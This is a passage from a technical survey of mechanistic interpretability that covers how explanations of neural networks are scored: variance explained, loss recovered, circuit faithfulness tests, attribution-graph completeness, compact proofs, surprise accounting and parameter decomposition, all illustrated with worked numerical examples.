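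The network uses the 5%. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction for the hard feature, they could reverse the answer to the hard question on every input without changing the answer to the easy one. This took a smaller push than reversing the easy answer did, because the two answers to the hard question lie closer together in activation space.

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. It learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance devoted to that feature keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard one. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

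The rest comes from the number of ways a network can encode a nonlinear feature. A network can represent a single bit with one direction, but it has to compute parity through intermediate steps, and these can vary. For example, a network could have one neuron for each of the eight four-bit patterns that contain an odd number of 1s, and output "odd" whenever any of them fires. Each neuron fires on one input in 16. Parity alone explains only 1/15 of these neurons' variance, or about 7%, because knowing that the number of 1s is odd doesn't tell us which neuron fires. The other 93% seems unrelated to parity, even though the neurons are only used to compute it.

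Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by predicting the activations from all 16 patterns of the four bits, which captures any way of encoding their parity. The gap remained when the network learned both features together. It disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one. Both causes are needed to explain the difference.

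### What 90% can leave out

An analyst could explain 90% of the variance in this layer and still miss parity completely, along with another five percentage points of variance. The explanation would be perfect on one of the network's two tasks and at chance on the other. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar when they kept only the directions with the most variance. With two directions, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question were at chance until they kept at least four.

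The remaining 10% of the variance could contain two features that account for 5% each or, in a larger network with smaller features, 1,000 that account for 0.01% each. Rare features add so little variance that an SAE could explain 99.999% of the total and still miss a feature that appears on one token in a million. Lampinen and colleagues found that rarer features in their networks took up less variance than equally difficult common ones, even though the networks had learned both perfectly.

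These are worst cases, and the bias doesn't always favour simple features. In ResNets, a type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour is easier to learn. Some small networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. In transformers, a feature's share of the variance also depended on its position in the output and how many values it could take. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that hard features always account for less variance.

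We also can't tell from the toy networks how often SAEs miss something important in a language model. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that training an SAE to minimise squared error may bias it towards high-variance features, but they don't measure this bias.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) supports the concern in a larger model. It compares six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B and tests whether the effects of changing single latents predict the effect of changing several together. FVU was almost useless for identifying where these predictions had the wrong sign, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 across three tasks. A score designed to measure how well the effects combine had correlations between 0.27 and 0.43.

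*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model trained on astronomical data. One SAE had an FVU of only 3.2%. The researchers then tested 15 dictionaries by using their directions to change the model's output. All did better than random directions, but FVU did not predict which would work best. On average they also did worse than principal component analysis, which takes much less compute and picks the directions with the most variance, so high-variance directions can evidently be important too.

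### Can causal tests find what variance misses?

The obvious reply is that nobody should rely on variance alone. If researchers remove everything they haven't explained and run what is left, a missing feature should show up as a change in behaviour. In the toy network this works very well, since the answers to the hard question fall to chance as soon as parity is gone. An explanation that passes such a test is in a much stronger position than one that merely has a low FVU. (How well SAEs do when researchers insert their output into a language model is a separate measurement.)

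Lampinen and colleagues (2025) accept that causal tests give stronger evidence but doubt that they can guarantee a complete account. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as regression, clustering or principal component analysis, which favour high-variance features. The intervention may then confirm that each chosen feature matters without revealing the features that nobody chose. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

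A strong intervention can also hide other causes. Suppose two mechanisms each make a model more likely to output "John". If researchers amplify one enough, the model will output "John" whatever the other does, and they may conclude they have found the only mechanism.

In the toy network, all but two dimensions of the last layer must be irrelevant to the answers, so an analyst who ignored variance and gave every direction equal weight would spend most of the time on noise. Networks also needn't store information in a readable form, since homomorphic encryption lets computers calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout.

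Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, across varied conditions, and then checking which parts of the network each behaviour depends on. This is simple when the network answers only two questions. But an analyst who knew only about the easy question could get perfect results on every causal test of its answers and have no reason to look for the hard one, parity.

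## How much behaviour the explained parts reproduce

A reconstruction can be close to the true activations and still leave out something the network needs. Researchers can check this by running the network on the explained parts alone and measuring how much of its performance remains. The result depends on which behaviour they test and what they replace the removed parts with.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

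The usual score for an SAE is loss recovered, which Barez and colleagues call loss recovery. Ablating the activations raises the model's loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase avoided by substituting the SAE's reconstruction instead. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) ablates the activations by setting them to zero, so an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

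Other baselines include mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation, and resample ablation, which substitutes the activation from a different, randomly chosen input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes substituting the constant value that reduces performance least.

None of these substitutes carries any information about the current text, but some disrupt the model more than others. Later layers don't normally receive a vector of zeros, so zeros can raise the loss a lot. An average vector is closer to what those layers normally receive. A resampled vector is realistic, but it comes from a different text and may push the model towards a specific wrong answer.

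Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.4 with an SAE in place. With invented but plausible baselines, the score could be any of these:

| Baseline | Loss after ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10.0 | 95% |
| Resampled | 7.0 | 92% |
| Mean | 6.0 | 90% |
| Best constant | 4.0 | 80% |

The SAE is equally good in every row. The best constant always gives the lowest score of the four, because the average loss over many random substitutes can't be lower than the loss with the best single substitute.

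The choice of layer has a similar effect. Ablating the residual stream raises the loss sharply because the stream carries everything the model has computed so far, while a single MLP layer only adds to it. If ablating an MLP layer raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.5, an SAE whose reconstruction gave a loss of 2.4 would have recovered 20%.

### Converting lost performance into training compute

Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to a baseline in which the residual stream is set to zero. They put this figure in a footnote because they considered it flattering. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a very poor explanation gets a high score.

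The preferred measure in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" is the compute needed to train a model with the same loss as the model running with the sparse autoencoder (SAE). When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Suppose the full model has a loss of 1.8, every tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by 10%, and zeroing the activations gives a loss of 11.8. (These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the published pair.)

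| Training compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.80 | 100% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 1.85 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 1.98 | 98.2% |
| 1% | 2.18 | 96.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.40 | 94.0% |

On this scale, an SAE would still recover 94% of the loss even if it made the model perform only as well as one trained with a thousandth of the compute.

The compute figure is easier to interpret, but it doesn't mean that anyone had explained 10% of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at only one point, about five-sixths of the way through the network, and every other layer ran as usual. They also used passages of 64 tokens, so the test didn't cover anything GPT-4 does with long documents. Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. A model trained with a tenth of the compute may never have learned to do a hard calculation, whereas GPT-4 with an SAE might still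 do the calculation but get some obscure names wrong.

### What the last few per cent of loss can contain

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the field was very far from ambitious success. One of his main reasons was that work at the time failed to explain much of models' performance, and he still thought so after seeing the first results from SAEs.

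An explanation can get a high loss-recovered score and still miss rarely used abilities because, like rare features, they have little effect on the average loss. Suppose the ability to spot a flaw in a proof matters on one token in 2,000 and lowers the loss there by 2. It then lowers the average loss by 0.001. If the gap between the normal and the zero-ablated loss is 10, the ability accounts for 0.01% of loss recovered. An explanation could leave out a hundred such abilities and still score 99%.

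On the figures in the table above, everything a model gains from the last tenfold increase in training compute falls within the last 1.8% of loss recovered. People worry about frontier models largely because of what they can do that earlier models couldn't, so it is important to explain the last few per cent.

One reader of the dialogue wanted researchers to keep working on whatever their explanations left out until they had recovered 99% of the loss. Another replied that people had tried this, and that with existing methods the explanation ends up including a large fraction of the model, which defeats the purpose. The first reader blamed primitive methods for this, while the second suspected that networks really are that messy.

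The second reader also doubted that interpretability has to reach 99% to be useful. That seems right for many purposes. An engineer who wants to know why a model refuses a harmless request may need only a small part of the mechanism. But someone who wants to know how the model does what its predecessor couldn't will probably need the part that is still unexplained.

### Three criteria for a circuit

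Loss recovered reflects everything a model does with text, but a circuit is supposed to explain only one behaviour, so researchers can test it more precisely. The standard criteria for testing circuits come from a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

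"Interpretability in the Wild" proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. The paper measured performance by subtracting the model's logit for "John" from its logit for "Mary". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

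Let F be the average difference between the two logits, M the whole model and C the circuit. The criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M). The circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model when researchers ablate everything else. The 26 heads achieved about 87% of the model's difference.
- **Completeness:** F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K) for every set K of heads in the circuit. If removing the same heads ruins the circuit but not the model, the model must have other heads that do the job.
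- **Minimality:** for every head in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing the head as well as K makes a large difference. Otherwise the head isn't contributing anything.

Completeness is the hardest to test, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and researchers can only sample them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that too small a sample gives unreliable results. The paper instead uses a simpler test, removing the whole circuit from the model to see whether performance collapses.

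*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines "completeness" in that test as the share of performance that remains after the circuit is removed. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and a perfect circuit scores 0.

Whether a circuit counts as minimal depends partly on how finely researchers divide the network. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a circuit that fails the minimality test can pass it after researchers divide a component into smaller pieces, even though a finer division should make it easier to find pieces that don't matter.

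### Backup parts that single ablations miss

Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the name, backup heads took over. This makes ablation a poor guide to which parts matter, because removing either the main heads or the backups may have little effect if the other set remains.

Chen and colleagues describe such cases in terms of logic gates. Suppose that two heads, A and B, both feed into a third component that helps to produce "Mary":

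| Gate | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both heads) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| OR (needs either head) | Works | Works | Fails |
| ADDER (sums their effects) | Weaker | Weaker | Fails |

Most searches for circuits start with a normal run of the model and corrupt one connection at a time. If two connections feed an OR gate, neither seems to matter on its own. A search that scores every connection separately, using a linear approximation, will miss both. A search that permanently deletes whatever seems unnecessary will delete whichever of the two it tests first, then keep the other because it has become essential.

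A search in the opposite direction starts with a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time. Restoring either head in an OR gate brings the answer back, so this search finds both. It can miss AND gates, where restoring one head has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They classify connections that only the earlier search finds as AND gates, those that only the restoring search finds as OR gates, and those that both find as ADDER gates. The two searches have to be about equally strict, or some ADDER gates end up in the wrong group.

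In the language models studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connected different functions that a task required.

Their analysis also shows that a circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score and still leave out mechanisms that can produce the behaviour. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one branch of each OR gate. If any one of ten independent mechanisms were enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing just one of them could reproduce it perfectly. Disabling that mechanism would not stop the behaviour, because the other nine could still produce it.

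### Scores that depend on the method and the sample

In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) rescored several published circuits using different types of ablation. One was a circuit in the model Pythia 2.8B that identifies which sport a famous athlete plays. Its discoverers had used mean ablation and counted how often the right sport scored higher than two others. With resample ablation instead, the circuit's score fell to zero.

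Random guessing would get about a third of the answers right, so the resampled activations were probably pushing the model towards the wrong sport. The result is a little unfair to the original researchers, who were trying to locate a step in the process and didn't claim to have the full circuit. Still, it shows how much can depend on one technical choice. Researchers must also decide whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and whether to do so at every token or only some. Scores also varied a lot between individual prompts, whichever type of ablation the researchers used.

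This is partly because each type of ablation tests a different claim. If researchers replace the activations in the rest of the model with their average over many sentences about people giving things to each other, that average still indicates that the next word should be a name. The circuit then only has to determine which name. If they use zeros instead, the circuit also has to determine that the next word should be a name.

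The choice of prompts also matters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that should come with a margin of error. They used three small models and three standard tasks, including the one with Mary and John. For each dataset, they resampled the prompts 100 times, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for the circuit again each time.

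They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the index is 60/140, or 43%. They found that small changes to the data or the settings could produce very different circuits. The importance of a single connection varied greatly from prompt to prompt even when they calculated it exactly, and the fast approximations that most researchers use added more noise.

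Some of this instability may come from redundancy, since a search may keep a different branch of an OR gate each time. If so, the different circuits could all be real mechanisms, and it would be a mistake to call any one of them *the* circuit.

### Scoring an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's attribution graphs and two scores for how much of a prompt's computation a graph captures. The method uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so they can replace the layer. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

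A graph has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An error node influences other nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace the computation back past it.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two scores simply. The completeness score is the fraction of a node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the answer. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node.

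Suppose the prompt activates feature A, which activates feature B, which produces the answer. At each of the three steps, 80% of the input comes from the previous step and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, because it gives partial credit for each step and each node gets 80% of its input from explained sources. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, because it counts only explanations that are unbroken from the prompt to the answer.

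Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which an 18-layer research model completes with "telephone". Both types of transcoder had 10 million features in total:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so the large gap in replacement scores must come mainly from something else, probably the number of steps in each path. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones, where the same concept often activated itself again in layer after layer. If every step keeps the same share, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer ones, which are close to the actual scores.

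The shorter paths in a cross-layer graph are not necessarily more accurate. If the original model passes a concept from layer to layer, the graph hides that process, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it would then be unfaithful to the model.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so researchers prune it and count the deleted nodes as errors. On a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70. Completeness rose to 0.87 with 236 nodes and fell to 0.58 with 27.

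### What raises the graph scores

Later projects report higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are small, and the prompts may have been easier, so the method may have improved less than the higher scores suggest.

A higher score can also come from using more features at once. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four types of transcoder, and the one with the worst FVU had the second-highest replacement score. It had 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring type, so there were more paths for influence that bypassed the error nodes.

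Researchers can skip the transcoder and build the graph from the model's own MLP neurons. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), keeping all the neurons gives a replacement score of 1.0 because there is no reconstruction error. However, the graph is then far too large to read. A replacement score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active units and some evidence that people can interpret them.

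Graph scores can get worse while the transcoders get better at reproducing behaviour. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

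### Why only half the top answers match

The graph scores describe how influence flows through a prompt. A more demanding test is to run the model with every MLP layer's output replaced by the transcoder's. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model. The transcoder's reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, but the modified model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only about 50% of the test prompts.

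One reason is that errors build up. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in this test each layer receives activations that earlier errors have already distorted. Another is that the test used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so a small disturbance could change the top answer. The match would presumably be better on ordinary text, which has many predictable tokens.

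The attribution graphs come from a different version of the model, a local replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues build for each prompt. It adds the missing error back at every layer and holds the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that its output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

To get such evidence, they changed features and checked whether the two models responded alike. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the first feature. These results suggest that the graphs are a useful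 guide to which features influence which others, but are less reliable across many layers.

### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that is given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The more interesting step is that an attention head picked out that word because it had followed the previous "Aunt". The graph can't show this step because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

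The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a feature on the correct option, but not how the model recognised that 1945 was correct. The researchers found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

Fixed attention patterns don't count as errors, so a graph could have a completeness of 1.0 and still not explain how the model chose its answer.

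The published diagrams also leave out features that the researchers considered boring but necessary, such as one that detects that a prompt is a maths problem. The researchers chose not to measure how much behaviour the simplified diagrams account for. The 0.70 for the acronym prompt applies to the 55-node graph, and a diagram with only a few boxes would presumably score lower.

The graph also normally leaves out inactive features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off. To explain why the model makes up facts about someone, researchers need to know why those features were inactive.

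Finally, the scores are averages or examples, and the graphs can be much worse on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes often prevent them from tracing the important circuits. This may help explain why Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

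### How concentrated the computation is

If a small part of a network produces most of its output on any given prompt, explaining that part could be enough to account for most of the network's behaviour. Two studies from 2026 suggest that computation is quite concentrated, though the degree varies with the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues at Transluce studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should be followed by "have", not "has". They ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Removing those 200 destroyed almost all of the model's preference for the correct form.

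The task is very narrow, though. The score measures only whether the model rates one form of a verb as more likely than another, so the 200 neurons don't have to account for why it predicts a verb at all, or that particular verb. The experiment also left the attention heads in place. Predicting text in general takes many more neurons. Tigges and colleagues had to keep about 7.8% of the available neurons on each token, and the loss still rose by 2.9%.

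In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters process general text. They treated each model as a graph in which every attention head, MLP layer and residual link contributes a connection at each token. They worked backwards from the final output, repeatedly adding the connection that supplied the largest share of its target's input. They then ran the model using only the selected connections.

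About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token, and about 1% recovered 40–60% of the total probability that the model spreads over possible next tokens. Recovering much more took about ten times as many connections. Most of the small core of connections was in the early layers, and later layers gradually refined its rough prediction.

However, 0.1% of the connections may account for much more than 0.1% of the computation. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, a text of 100 tokens produces about 5 million connections, nearly all of them from attention heads. Only about 3,100 are MLP connections, but each of those represents a whole layer of thousands of neurons. A core of 0.1% contains about 5,000 connections, which could include every MLP layer at every token.

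The core also seems to handle the simpler part of prediction. Kervadec and colleagues found that the smallest subgraphs reflected shallow statistics, such as how common each word is. Models needed more connections when they were less certain of the next word or when that word was rare.

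## Understanding measured by proofs and short descriptions

Running the explained parts of a network on their own shows how well they perform on the inputs researchers try. Researchers can also judge an explanation by the work it saves. Someone who understands why two odd numbers always add to an even one doesn't have to check any sums. Similarly, someone who understood a network should be able to establish how it behaves on all its inputs without running it on each one.

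### Proofs about a network that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers with one attention head and no MLP layers. They trained 151 of these networks, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

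The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. On the input 12, 40, 41, 7, about 77% of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the network outputs 41.

Gross and colleagues wrote computer-assisted proofs that a network trained to find the largest of four numbers has at least a certain accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Roughly speaking, if the network is right on 12, 40, 12, 20 and on 7, 40, 7, 20, it must also be right on 12, 40, 7, 20. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs use the whole mechanism, considering numbers two at a time and assuming the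 worst about everything else.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Free parameters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column measures what is left unexplained. It gives the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right. With no explanation, they would have to look up one score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

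A little understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the accuracy by 25 points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this tradeoff as a general way to grade explanations. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that computes a guarantee, then check how strong the guarantee is and how much computation it took.

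### Why small errors spoil the proofs

The networks get fewer than 30% of inputs wrong, but the shortest proof in the table can't rule out an error rate that high. Most of the gap between the proven bound and the actual error rate comes from the parts that the explanation leaves out.

Ordinary ablation gives the unexplained parts neutral values, but a proof has to hold even if they take the most harmful values possible. Gross and colleagues call using these worst-case values "pessimal ablation". For example, part of the networks' attention depends on the order of the numbers. Setting that part to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so it seems negligible under ordinary ablation, but a proof still has to allow for the damage it could do.

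Suppose the right answer leads by 30 points, and 100 unexplained parts each add or subtract 1 point. If the parts are unrelated, their total will cancel the lead only about one time in a thousand. But a proof has to allow for all 100 being negative, so it can't guarantee the right answer. The problem gets worse with more layers. If each layer could at worst double an error, a proof has to allow for ten layers multiplying it by 1,024, even if errors hardly grow in practice.

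Something similar happened in the experiment. The matrix that controls attention is a product of several smaller matrices. Its main pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so an approximation that keeps only this pattern has a small error. To save computation, the researchers also tried approximating the smaller matrices separately, but then they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

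Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why a network's errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability wouldn't remove the problem, because there would be no short explanation to find.

The strength of a guarantee depends partly on how good the explanation is. Among proofs of the same kind, networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern tended to get stronger guarantees. The skill of the person writing the proof also matters. Regrouping some of the sums raised one guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that researchers understand the network poorly, or only that they haven't found the best proof.

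### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes making estimates instead. These assume that the unexplained parts are unrelated unless someone points out a pattern. For the 100 parts above, that means expecting a total of around 10 points in either direction, rather than the worst case of 100. ARC's estimates for the largest-number networks were much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs were. But an estimate can be badly wrong if there is a pattern that nobody has noticed.

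ARC measures the quality of such an explanation by adding up two kinds of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term grows with every detail the explanation has to specify, and the second measures what remains unexplained.

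ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. One half of the circuit combines them into a single value using AND, OR and NOT gates. The other half does the same with a different arrangement of gates, and a final OR gate combines the two values. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each of these outputs has 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads, for a total of 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the surprise falls to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, per output.

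The full explanation is that the second half is the exact opposite of the first. For example, where the first half has "A AND B", the second has "NOT A OR NOT B". So for any input, one of the halves is TRUE, which makes the final output TRUE. To show this, we have to match 15 pairs of NOT gates (or missing NOT gates) and then 7 pairs of AND and OR gates. Each pair takes 1 bit.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of explanation | Surprise left | Total |
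|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and removes just over 15 bits of surprise, so by itself it hardly seems worth knowing. But it makes the next step possible, where another 7 bits of description remove all the remaining surprise. Partial understanding can therefore score badly even when it is most of the way to a complete explanation.

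The saving grows quickly with the size of the circuit. A 16-input circuit of the same design would take 47 bits to explain, compared with 65,536 bits of surprise without an explanation.

The score depends on which alternatives were possible. If the final gate could have been any of four types, identifying it as an OR would have taken 2 bits instead of 1. The alternatives are easy to agree on for a toy circuit, but there is no agreed list for a trained language model.

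### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that, for a typical network of any given design, we can do at least as well by calculating from the weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. An explanation is still judged by how much computation it saves, but the comparison is now with sampling, which takes much less computation than checking every input.

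ARC has an algorithm that does this for networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. It estimates the distribution of activations in each layer from the distribution in the previous layer. In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on ARC's methods.

But random networks have learned nothing, and ARC has made much less progress in understanding the structure that training adds. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

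### When a short description doesn't help

Surprise accounting resembles an older principle, minimum description length, which favours the explanation that lets us write everything down in the fewest bits. But a short description may not help us understand a network. ARC points out that a very short program, containing the rules of the games and the training algorithm, plus a random seed, determines everything about AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. Nobody could learn from that program why AlphaZero prefers one move to another. Running it would only reproduce the network they were trying to understand.

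In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to account for the human reader. They start by adding the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour. Since researchers can compute that behaviour exactly, Gauderis and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the error and finding the shortest explanation within it. Every explained component must stay within the limit, not just the final output.

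They then divide the length of an explanation into two parts: the bits needed to describe the components and how they connect, and the bits needed to relate those components to concepts that people have. Suppose a new way of dividing up a network cuts the first part from 1,000 bits to 600 but raises the second from 200 to 700. The description of the network is shorter, but the total has gone up from 1,200 to 1,300, so the explanation is worse.

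Researchers can compute the first quantity, but the second depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that the two usually decrease together, because the regularities a network uses are often ones people recognise. Their framework is theoretical and still needs practical tools.

### Accounting for the weights

While SAEs and transcoders describe a network's activations, parameter decomposition divides up its weights, the learned numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three conditions for a good division. The parts should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. The first condition gives coverage an exact denominator, the original weights, so whatever the parts leave out can be found by subtracting their sum from those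 weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings, so the decomposition covers about 28 million parameters, or 42% of the total. Each subcomponent reads one direction from a layer's input and writes one direction to its output. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 mattered on each token.

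This description is much shorter than the original weights when it covers a single token, but it may be no shorter when it covers the whole network. Given the size of the model's layers, each subcomponent takes either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down. The 205 that matter on one token therefore take less than a million numbers, compared with 28 million for the original weights. All 10,000 subcomponents take between 15 and 38 million.

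With all the subcomponents active, the model predicted text as well as the original model had after 82% of its training. With only the subcomponents classed as important on each token active, it matched the original after 8–12% of its training. The figure for GPT-4 with an SAE at a single point is similar, at 10%, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

A separate component for every text could produce good predictions, just as an SAE with a latent for every possible vector could reconstruct activations perfectly. To exclude such lookup tables, Bushnaq and colleagues also require that removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents leaves the output almost unchanged.

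Their decomposition only partly meets this requirement. They searched for the most damaging combination and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, which was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Compact proofs have a similar difficulty, since leftovers that are harmless in normal use can do great damage in the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

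They also acknowledge that they have mapped which subcomponents influence which, but not yet the functions by which one depends on another.

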